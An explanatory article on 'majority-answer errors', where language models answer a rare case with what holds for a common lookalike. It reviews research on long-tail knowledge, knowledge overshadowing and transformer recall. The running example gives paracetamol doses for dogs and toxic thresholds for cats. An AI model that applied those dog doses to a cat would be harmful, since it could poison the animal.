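# How language models misapply majority-case knowledge to rare lookalike subpopulations

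## What the error is, and when the common answer is a fair guess

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about medicine, animals, law and much else. The models learn from an enormous body of writing that covers some cases far more fully than others. It contains more about adults than about children, for example, and more about common diseases than about rare ones. Models sometimes make the mistake of answering a question about a rare case with what is true of the common case it resembles. The answer reads well and would be correct for the common case, so the person who asked has little reason to doubt it.

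Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) shows how this can do harm. British vets routinely give it to dogs. Bello and Dye (2023), in *Current perceptions and use of paracetamol in dogs among veterinary surgeons*, surveyed 450 of them and found that all but eight had prescribed it. They cite a recommended dose of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every eight hours. A tablet combining paracetamol with codeine has been licensed for dogs in the UK since 1993. The Veterinary Medicines Directorate's *Summary of Product Characteristics* for that tablet sets a higher dose, one 400 mg tablet per 12 kg every eight hours (about 33 mg/kg) for up to five days, and includes the instruction "Do not use this product for cats."

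The reason lies in the liver, where most mammals dispose of paracetamol by attaching either glucuronic acid or sulfate to it. Cats have very little of the enzyme needed to attach glucuronic acid. Hovda explains in *Toxicoses From Human Analgesics in Animals* that they rely mainly on sulfate, and that toxic by-products form once that route reaches its capacity. These by-products injure the liver and turn haemoglobin into a form that cannot carry oxygen, which colours the gums brown. *The toxicity and biotransformation of single doses of acetaminophen* showed this limit in an experiment on cats and dogs. As the dose rose, the share of the drug that cats excreted as sulfate fell, while the share that dogs excreted by their main route held steady. Doses of 20, 60 and 120 mg/kg in cats had roughly the same effects as 100, 200 and 500 mg/kg in dogs.

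The difference in the enzyme itself is larger still. *Molecular basis for deficient acetaminophen glucuronidation in cats* (1997) reports that its maximum rate in liver samples was 0.025 nanomoles per minute per milligram in cats and 0.92 in dogs, about 37 times as high. In *Evolution of a Major Drug Metabolizing Enzyme Defect in the Domestic Cat*, Shrestha, Reed and colleagues (2011) traced the defect to a broken gene, which they found in all 18 members of the cat family they examined, including tigers. Dogs have a working copy, and so do mongooses and the weasel family, which eat as much meat as cats do. A person or a program therefore can't infer the exception from diet alone and has to have learned it.

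Now suppose that an owner asks how much paracetamol to give a limping 4 kg cat, and a model replies with the licensed dose for a small dog, half a tablet every eight hours. That is 200 mg, or 50 mg/kg. Hovda gives 40 to 50 mg/kg as the usual poisonous amount for cats and reports some falling ill at 10, whereas dogs show no acute signs below 100. Even the lower dose in Bello and Dye's paper would reach the bottom of the cat's danger range, and *N-Acetylcysteine and Its Immunomodulatory Properties in Humans and Domesticated Animals* states flatly that no safe dose for cats exists. (Warnings about cats and paracetamol are easy to find, and a current model may well get this particular question right. It serves here to fix the terms.)

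The dog is the **majority case**, the kind of case that is common in the training data. The cat is the **lookalike case**, which is rarer and similar in most respects but has a different right answer. The shared features are a small furry pet, a limp, and an owner with a packet of tablets. The word "cat" is the **distinguishing detail**. A **majority-answer error** is a wrong answer to the lookalike case that would have been right for the majority case.

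*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits a question into the part that two cases share and the part that differs. Its title refers to an often-seen fact suppressing a rarer one that shares most of its wording. In a simplified version of its scheme, X is the shared wording, a is the detail that marks the majority case, and b is the detail that marks the lookalike. The right answer is Y_a for the majority case and Y_b for the lookalike. The error is answering Y_a to a question made up of X and b. Other mistakes fall outside this definition, such as giving a dose that suits neither animal, or the reverse mistake of refusing a dog paracetamol because cats cannot take it.

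### Where a model's answers come from

In *pretraining*, developers show a model a vast collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model learns a fact about cats and paracetamol at this stage, it does so because the fact helps it predict text. In *fine-tuning*, developers then train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests or suits a specialist field.

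A few topics make up much of the pretraining text, while a very large number, called the *long tail*, appear only rarely. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the pretraining data, the more likely a model is to make something up about it.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which some researchers call thinking. This reasoning can affect the answer because a model predicts each new word from all the words before it. Once it has written "the patient is a cat, and cats clear this drug poorly", it predicts the dose from text that includes that sentence.

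### Three ways to give a cat the dog's dose

The model may not have learned in training that cats differ, or it may have learned this and failed to apply it. It may also have guessed because the owner wrote only "my pet". The reply looks the same in all three cases, but the fix differs. The first requires supplying the fact, the second getting the model to use it, and the third getting the model to ask a question.

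The obvious way to tell whether a model doesn't know an exception or just failed to use it is to ask about the exception by itself in a fresh conversation, with a question such as "Can cats take paracetamol?" If the model answers correctly but still recommends half a tablet for the limping cat, it learned the exception and did not use it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never learned the exception, because a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for this difference on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in more than half of its attempts when given the original passage up to the missing words. It counted the fact as known only if the model also met the same threshold on four ordinary questions about it, two phrased in each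 direction.

The strongest models at the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not directly recall 26 to 34%. Rarity hurt recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones, but among the encoded facts it recalled 84.6% of the popular and only 63.3% of the obscure. When the reasoning-trained models could think first, they recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly. Wikipedia is an easy test because developers almost certainly train on it, whereas a dosing exception in a specialist journal could be missing from the training data altogether. Still, if a model fails the direct question, testers should try a passage that leads up to the fact, and separately give the model room to reason, before concluding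 that it never learned the fact.

A model can also state an exception when asked and then fail to use it in a decision. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested this in cancer treatment, where some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug. The researchers asked each model whether a given mutation causes resistance, and in a separate exchange tested whether it endorsed the drug for a patient with that mutation. Across 312 cases of resistance, the seven models stated the fact between 63.5% and 88.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 9.9% of the cases where it had stated the resistance and 58.9% of those where it had said it didn't know. Its errors therefore seem to come mostly from missing knowledge, and partly from not using knowledge it had. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, stated the resistance more often than any other, but the mutation had among the weakest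 effects on its recommendations. The paper acknowledges a limitation in comparing known and unknown cases. Each model's own answers determined which cases counted as known, so the unknown group may contain more of the harder cases.

Other medical evidence from 2026 suggests that, among leading models, failing to use knowledge has become a larger problem than lacking it. *LiveMedBench* (2026) examined the hundred worst answers from each of six models. For the leading models, gaps in knowledge accounted for 0 to 8% of the errors, neglect of the patient's particular context for 35 to 48%, and stretching a guideline too far for another 22 to 32%. GPT-4.1 wrote the error descriptions, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but careless grading is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 35%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026)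 used linked questions in which changing one fact about the patient changes the answer. Proprietary models averaged 56.2% on the altered versions and models specialised for medicine only 38.3%, and representative mistakes again suggested a problem beyond missing medical knowledge. The models were right only when a safety rule applied more than twice as often as they were right only when it did not. They tended to keep a warning after the patient's details had removed the reason for it, so ignoring a detail can also make an answer too cautious.

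In the case of the unnamed pet, the question should be examined before the model. The test is whether the right answer changes when the missing detail is filled in each way it could go. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to clinical scores such as CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so is at high risk whatever the missing details are. But if a patient has high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes, and no recorded age or history of stroke, the total could be anything from one to four, so the record doesn't settle whether the risk is high. The right answer about "my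 pet" likewise depends on the missing detail.

Models can apply the test when asked to directly, provided they reason first. Watanabe and colleagues showed each model two incomplete cases and asked which one contained enough information to settle the question, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 34.2% without reasoning to 1.7% at full reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 42.5% to 12.5%. When the researchers added another relevant fact to the undecidable case that still didn't settle it, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate with reasoning rose to 23.3%.

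Language models often fail to notice missing details unless prompted. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at declining questions they could not properly answer, and that training models to reason made them worse at it. Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave research agents (models that search and then write a report) questions with key details removed, and sorted the replies by whether the agent overlooked the gap, stated an assumption, or asked for clarification. Every agent most often overlooked the gap. In three of four conditions, replies that stated an assumption lost more quality than replies that overlooked the gap.

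### When the common answer is right

Models keep guessing partly because guessing often works. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of medical cases with information held back, a mid-sized model still reached the right answer 60 to 70% of the time without asking anything. Common conditions account for most cases, so a model that favours them is often reasoning well.

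How far it should lean is a matter of arithmetic. The *base rate* is how common a condition is before anyone knows the details of the individual case. A finding then shifts the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, give the rule:

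odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose disease A is 100 times as common as disease B, and every patient has one or the other. Then there are 10,000 people with A for every 100 with B. If a finding appears in half of the people with B and 1% of those with A, 50 people with B have it and 100 with A do. A patient with the finding is therefore twice as likely to have A, even though the finding is 50 times as common among people with B and seems characteristic of that disease. If the finding instead appears in only 0.1% of people with A, it is 500 times as common among people with B. Then 50 people with B have it and only 10 with A do, so a patient with the finding is five times as likely to have B. The two diseases are equally likely when the finding is exactly 100 times as common among people with B as among people with A.

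Real findings seldom reach such ratios. Parikh and colleagues class anything above 10 as large, and in one of their examples a glaucoma test with a ratio of 20 raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 2.5% to only about 38%. It usually takes several findings together to make a rare diagnosis the more likely one. Their ratios multiply if the findings are independent of one another within each disease, so findings with ratios of 50 and 10 have a combined ratio of 500.

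This restricts what should count as a majority-answer error. If the whole description makes A twice as likely as B, then "A" is the right answer to the question of which disease is likelier, even for the one patient in three who has B. A test that marks it wrong penalises sound inference. The model makes the error when the details, taken together, make B likelier and it still answers A. Once the owner has written "cat", the animal can't be a dog, so how common dogs are has no bearing on the dose.

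The most likely answer can still be a poor one to act on. A doctor facing those 2 to 1 odds would test for B if B were deadly and the test cheap. Suppose that nine in ten questions about paracetamol for an unnamed pet concern dogs and the rest concern cats. The dog's dose is then the best single guess, but it would poison a cat, and asking the owner which animal they have would take only a few seconds.

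## How unequal training data teaches a model to ignore the distinguishing detail

A model's *loss* on a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.693 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.6 nats. Pretraining changes the model's parameters to lower its average loss, so how well the model learns a distinction depends on how much the distinction lowers that average.

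Take 1,000 training statements about the dose of a drug for a small pet, identical except for the species and the dose. Of these, 990 concern dogs and 10 concern cats. A model that ignores the species can do no better than give the dog's dose a probability of 0.99 every time and the cat's dose 0.01. It then loses about 0.01 nats on each dog statement and 4.6 on each cat statement, so its average loss is

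−(0.99 × ln 0.99) − (0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056 nats per statement

A model that used the species could bring the loss to zero, so learning the species can reduce the loss by at most 0.056 nats. If the text had 500 statements of each kind, a model that ignored the species would have a loss of 0.693 nats. Although the species matters just as much to the cat in both cases, the pressure to learn it is about 12 times weaker in the unequal text.

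An average score doesn't show this result. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it is right about every dog and wrong about every cat, so it scores 99% overall, but its *worst-group accuracy* (its accuracy on the kind of case where it does worst) is zero.

The pressure to learn the species distinction is weakest, relative to the pressure to learn other things, at the start of training. Suppose that the dose is a single token and that an untrained model treats 50,000 tokens as equally likely. Its loss is then 10.8 nats on each statement. Learning that such sentences usually end in the dog's dose removes 99.5% of that loss, and the model can learn this without using the species. The ten cat statements then account for 82% of the remaining loss, so further training on the same text should mainly improve the model's predictions for cats. Whether the model gets that far depends on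 how long training lasts and how many other small reductions in loss the rest of the text offers.

### Facts that the model has barely seen

Many exceptions appear in the training text only once or never. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyses how a learning program should treat an example unlike any other. The paper models data as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background. When a program has seen only one example of a subpopulation, that example may be an outlier that will almost never recur, or it may represent a real but uncommon kind that makes up about one in *n* of all cases, where *n* is the number of training examples. Ignoring an outlier barely affects accuracy, but ignoring the uncommon kind means getting all its members wrong. A single example isn't enough to distinguish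 the two, so the most accurate policy is to memorise both.

Feldman counts a model's answer to a training example as memorised if the model gets it right after training on that example but would probably have got it wrong without it. A model would have to memorise how cats react to paracetamol, because it couldn't infer this from other animals.

Not memorising can make a program much less accurate. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a program that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model, can also harm rare groups disproportionately.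 The theory concerns programs that sort things into classes, so its numbers don't apply to chatbots, though chatbots face the same dilemma about single examples. A follow-up, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), argues that memorising rare examples also helps a program handle new combinations of them.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a fact's rarity in the pretraining data affects language models' accuracy. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who were given the background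 text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy on those questions dropped, most of all for questions that many of the removed documents had covered.

Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted whether the model would be right. The documents that mattered were those linking the two. A model may have read a great deal about cats and about paracetamol but little about the two together. Kandpal and colleagues also compared five collections of training text and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.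 Adding another large web crawl would therefore add more text about cats but also more about dogs, so the imbalance would remain.

Kalai and Vempala gave a statistical reason why models make up rare facts instead of leaving them out. They proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated pretrained model, meaning one whose probabilities match real frequencies, will invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A fact is arbitrary if nothing else in the data would let anyone work it out, as with a stranger's birthday. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A calibrated model has to give some probability to those unseen facts, but nothing in its training data distinguishes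 the true ones from the false. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the bound empirically and describes a tension between being calibrated and being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that the training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

As the 2023 paper notes, the proof gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the details of published books and articles. Models have still been notorious for getting these wrong.

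References to publications also provide some of the best evidence on newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. As a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, which most developers keep secret, they used the number of scholarly works about it. For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was

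score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as asking it about a topic with 1,600 times as many works. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

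DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. However, each score is based on ten references, and the two topics are at opposite ends of the scale. Over all 24 topics, the same model's scores had almost no correlation with how common the topic was (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all the models), because nearly all its references were right. The best models of 2026 may therefore have closed much of the gap for moderately rare topics, though they still have difficulty with very rare ones. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall obscure facts it had stored.

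Recent experiments on small models, whose training text researchers can search, fill in some details:

- *NanoKnow* (2026) found that the accuracy of a small open model called nanochat more than doubled between answers that appeared in one to five training documents and answers that appeared in more than fifty.
- Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, tested whether 16 small models could tell a correct use of a word from an incorrect one. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points from frequent words to rare ones in models trained on 10 million words of text, and by 16 points in models trained on 100 million. A word that appeared a given number of times was better learned in the larger collection, so unrelated text seems to help with rare items too.
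- *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with how often a thing appears and also with how often the particular name for it does. An exception that a model learned from British pages about paracetamol might be harder to recall for an owner who asks about acetaminophen.
- *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine when a model learns or forgets a fact.

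This helps explain why a model might not have learned the dose for cats, but not why its wrong answer is so often the dose for dogs.

### A common fact against a rarer one

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. In each case the model answered most of the question but ignored one condition, usually one with a more common counterpart in the training text.

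A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens, so the researchers built training data in which they controlled the imbalance. Each set of statements shared most of its wording. Several majority statements had different details but the same answer, and one lookalike statement had its own detail and its own answer. In a set with a ratio of 5 to 1, for example, the same question about where an event took place had the answer "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. The facts were invented, so a model could not have met them in pretraining. After training, the researchers asked about both kinds of case and calculated a relative error rate:

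R = HR / RR

The recall rate (RR) is the share of majority questions that the model answers with the majority answer. The hallucination rate (HR) is the share of lookalike questions to which it gives that same answer. R is HR divided by RR, so if a model gives the dog's dose for 90% of dogs and 45% of cats, R is 50%. Dividing by RR adjusts for how well the model has learned the majority answer. R does not measure how often the model answers lookalike questions correctly, because its other answers to them may also be wrong.

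The table lists some of the rates from 2024 next to the loss a model would incur by ignoring the detail, calculated as in the dog and cat example above.

| Majority statements per lookalike | Loss from ignoring the detail (nats) | R, Llama-2-7B, random tokens | R, Pythia-160M, random tokens | R, Llama-2-7B, invented event locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.305 | 78.5% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| 25 | 0.163 | 86.2% | 74.2% | 59.4% |
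| 50 | 0.097 | 96.3% | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 0.056 | 100.0% | 95.8% | 74.4% |

The error becomes more common as the benefit of learning the distinguishing detail shrinks. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in every task and model they tested, though error rates varied widely. On questions about the date of an event, with a 10-to-1 imbalance in the training data, the error rate was 45.7% for Llama-2-7B and only 16.5% for the much smaller Pythia-410M.

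In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. They trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. (The paper gives the amount of training data as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another.) They varied three things, one at a time, and found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

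R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

P is now the popularity ratio, the number of majority statements for each lookalike, and S is the size of the model. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. α, β and γ set how steep each line is, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where it would reach zero. Because the law is logarithmic, each doubling of P should add the same number of points to the error rate, whether the ratio goes from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1.

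L is the relative length, the total number of tokens in the shared wording and the distinguishing detail divided by the number in the detail. "How much paracetamol can I give my limping cat?" has eight shared words and one distinguishing word, so if each word is one token, L is 9. If the owner adds 90 words about the animal's diet and habits that would suit a dog equally well, L rises to 99. The paper illustrates this with GPT-4o and a version of Schrödinger's box in which the cat is dead from the start. The model correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive when the question was short, but 50% when the dead cat was one item in a longer list of the box's contents. This is a single pair of questions, so it shows only what the effect would look like in a large model.

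The researchers used the lines they had fitted to random tokens to forecast error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, covering times, places, gender, negation, logic and arithmetic. The forecasts were off by 8.0% on average. This is a relative error, so a forecast of 54% for a true rate of 50% would count as 8%. The test was fairly narrow, because the English data had the same artificial structure and range of ratios as the random tokens. The result is also hard to reconcile with those from 2024. In the table above, Llama-2-7B's rates for random tokens are about 26 to 29 points higher than its rates for locations at the same ratios, a far larger gap than 8%. Differences in statement length or training might account for this.

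The law also cannot hold at every ratio. R can exceed 100% only if a model gives the majority answer to lookalike cases more often than to majority cases, which would be strange. Yet a straight line through Llama-2-7B's rates at 10:1 and 100:1 reaches 121.5% at 1,000:1. The same line gives 57% at 1:1, where neither answer is in the majority. The true curve must flatten at the top and fall faster at the bottom. Ratios in real text can easily exceed 100:1, and most are unknown. Zhang and colleagues call precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge an open problem.

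Real distinguishing details should be easier to learn, perhaps much easier, than the random tokens used in the experiments, although no one has measured by how much. Those tokens were meaningless, so what a model learned about one set did not help with the next, but a word like "cat" helps a model predict thousands of other things, from diet to anatomy. People who write about an exception also tend to stress it.

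The researchers' explanation is that the model overgeneralises, learning the majority pattern so thoroughly that it extends it to cases where it doesn't belong. A 2024 finding that stronger weight decay made the error more frequent supports this explanation. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps parameters small so that a model learns broad patterns. The finding also fits Feldman's argument that limits on memorisation hurt rare groups the most. Both papers also offer a mathematical bound on the model's error for majority cases, which tightens as majority examples accumulate. The bound shows why the majority answer should become more reliable for dogs, but it does not by itself show that the model will give the same answer for cats.

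### Rarity or competition

The 2025 paper distinguishes overshadowing from the long-tail problem: "Even non-rare knowledge can be overshadowed by more dominant counterparts". If that is right, the two problems need different remedies. A model that has seen too little text about cats needs more of it. But if knowledge about dogs is overshadowing knowledge about cats, adding text about both in the same proportion would leave the average reduction in training loss from learning the difference as small as before.

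The experimental design gives some support to the claim. In the English-language tasks, each set contained exactly one lookalike statement, whether there were two majority statements or a hundred. A model therefore saw each lookalike fact equally often in every pass through the data. The error rate still rose with the ratio of majority to lookalike statements, so lack of exposure alone can't explain the errors.

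The experiments show that competition makes a model more likely to get a rare fact wrong, but because that fact appears only once per set, they don't show the same for a well-known fact. The evidence for that comes mainly from the questions put to OLMo-7B. In the Einstein example, the researchers counted 7,265 mentions in the training text for the negative condition and 11,365 for the affirmative one, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Thousands of mentions apparently didn't prevent the error, but this is one question to one model, and language models are known to overlook the word "not" for reasons that may have little to do with counts.

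### How long the error lasts, and whether larger models make it more

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar random-token experiment with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their main addition was testing the models after every pass through the training data. In many runs, the relative error rate climbed to nearly 100% early on and later fell to zero.

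They attribute this to the lookalikes' share of the total loss, which they tracked throughout training. At first the share is small, so training mostly improves the majority answer, and the model gives that answer to everything. Once the model has learned the majority answer, the lookalikes make up much of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct its answers for them. The arithmetic for the dogs and cats gives the same sequence.

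A higher ratio brought the error on sooner but also ended it sooner, which complicates the simple law. Huang and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to keeping the total amount of data fixed, so that a higher ratio left fewer lookalikes to memorise. With more data, the error started earlier and took longer to disappear. It also took longer to disappear when they fine-tuned a small model on invented facts in natural sentences, so real language is not always easier than random tokens. An error rate measured at a single moment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far training had got. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 40 passes and still found high rates, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

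Developers of large models usually have too much pretraining text to repeat it dozens of times, so many lookalike facts might still be in the overshadowed stage when training stops. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the error persists in finished models, but they did not measure it in one.

The evidence that larger models make the error more often is thin, though both of Zhang and colleagues' papers conclude that they do. The papers suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common ones. In the random-token results from 2024, the average error rates for five Pythia models were 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.7% at 410 million, 78.4% at both 1 billion and 1.4 billion, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The rate rose by less than five percentage points while model size increased more than seventeenfold. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest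 model had a higher error rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%. The larger differences come from comparing separate families, such as Pythia and Llama, which differ in much besides size. Even between families, the larger model doesn't always have the higher rate. GPT-J-6B had a higher rate than the larger Llama-2-7B on locations at 100:1.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger models began making the error sooner and recovered from it faster. They could therefore look worse than smaller models if training stopped early, but better if it continued.

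Larger models do better on rare facts in general. Kandpal and colleagues found this in 2022 and Smith and colleagues in 2026, with models more than a hundred times larger than any in the overshadowing experiments. But larger models still do better on common facts than on rare ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that improvements tend to concentrate on common facts, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the gap as persisting with scale, though it cites studies from 2023 and 2024.

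None of these studies shows how a much larger model handles the exceptions it still hasn't learned or fails to recall. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less. So a larger model may know the right dose for more kinds of animal and still give a confident wrong answer for the rest.

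## What happens inside the model when it knows the exception but does not use it

A model that has learned both the dose for dogs and the warning for cats stores them in the same parameters. Whether the warning affects the answer depends on what the model computes between reading the question and producing the next token. In open models, researchers can record these computations and alter them partway through to see whether the answer changes.

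### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the revision at layer *l* as

x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

Here x^l is the vector after that layer. The term a^l comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much it takes from that token. The term m^l comes from a block called an MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time and helps recall stored associations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit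 is the most likely to come next.

Suppose the text is "The Space Needle is in the city of". Recall then goes roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add associated information to the vector at "Needle", such as towers, Seattle and tourism.
2. Attention carries information from there to the last token, "of", where the model makes its prediction.
3. Attention heads in the later layers pick out the kind of information that the sentence asks for, and the logit of "Seattle" rises above the others.

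Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this sequence in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Among possible tokens, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in what attention passed on, so attention selects the answer from a large mixture. When the researchers replaced the subject's vector with an earlier version that the MLPs had not yet enriched, attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

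The replacement is causal evidence because the researchers changed something inside the model and the result changed, while the ranking is only a correlation. A researcher might be able to read the species off a model's vectors every time even if the model doesn't use it when choosing a dose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating this kind of correlation as proof that the model uses the information.

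The usual causal test is *patching*, which replaces an internal value with the value from a different input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle" until "Seattle" becomes much less likely, then restore internal values a few at a time to see which ones make "Seattle" likely again. A patch can also change an answer just by disturbing the model. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model handles demographic identity, controls for this by repeating each patch with values from unrelated groups and with the same values in shuffled order.

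### Where the distinguishing detail can lose

The word "cat" can fail to affect the dose at any stage of recall. In the early layers, its vector may gain information about fur and whiskers but not about drugs. If it does gain the warning about paracetamol, later attention heads may still draw mostly on "dose" and "paracetamol", so that little of the warning reaches the last token. Even if the warning gets there, it may be too weak to change the dose.

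Numbers make this last possibility clearer. Contributions to a logit add up, and the odds between two tokens are *e* raised to the difference between their logits. Suppose the shared wording puts the dog's dose 3 points ahead of the right answer, and the word "cat" reduces that lead by 2 points, to 1. The model then favours the dog's dose by about 2.7 to 1, compared with about 20 to 1 without the word "cat". It has used the distinguishing detail, but not enough to change its most likely answer. If it picked between the two answers at these odds, it would be right about a quarter of the time.

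*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes knowledge overshadowing to some parts of a prompt dominating the model's attention. Huang and colleagues looked for this in Pythia models they trained on random tokens. Each question had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so an attention head that spread its attention evenly would give the distinguishing token a weight of 0.2. As the majority-answer error became rarer during training, heads emerged that gave this token a weight above 0.2. Some of them disappeared when the error became more common. This is a correlation, and both changes could be effects of something else the model was learning.

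Huang and colleagues also intervened on a model, Pythia-410M, which they had fine-tuned on invented facts. They chose some lookalike questions to which it gave the majority answer, then removed internal connections that did little to distinguish the two kinds of case. The trimmed model answered these questions correctly. This is only weak causal evidence, because they chose how many connections to remove by how strongly the trimmed model favoured the right answer, and they left a full evaluation to future work. A convincing test would also check that the trimmed model still gets the majority questions right.

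### Two answers in competition

Ortu and colleagues studied a conflict that is easier to trace, between a fact the model remembers and a prompt that contradicts it. Given a typical prompt, "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model could copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Recalling "Apple" resembles a majority-answer error because the model gives the usual answer even though the prompt contains information that should change it. Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, gave the remembered answer 4% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B gave it 30% of the time.

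Attention heads in the later layers mainly determined whether the model gave the remembered answer, "Apple", or the answer in the prompt, "Google". Two of GPT-2's 144 heads supplied about 70% of the push towards "Apple", mostly by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". Disabling both heads cut the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share to 50%, and a similar change to three heads in Pythia also brought it to 50%. These interventions show that suppressing the answer in the prompt can cause a model to give the usual one.

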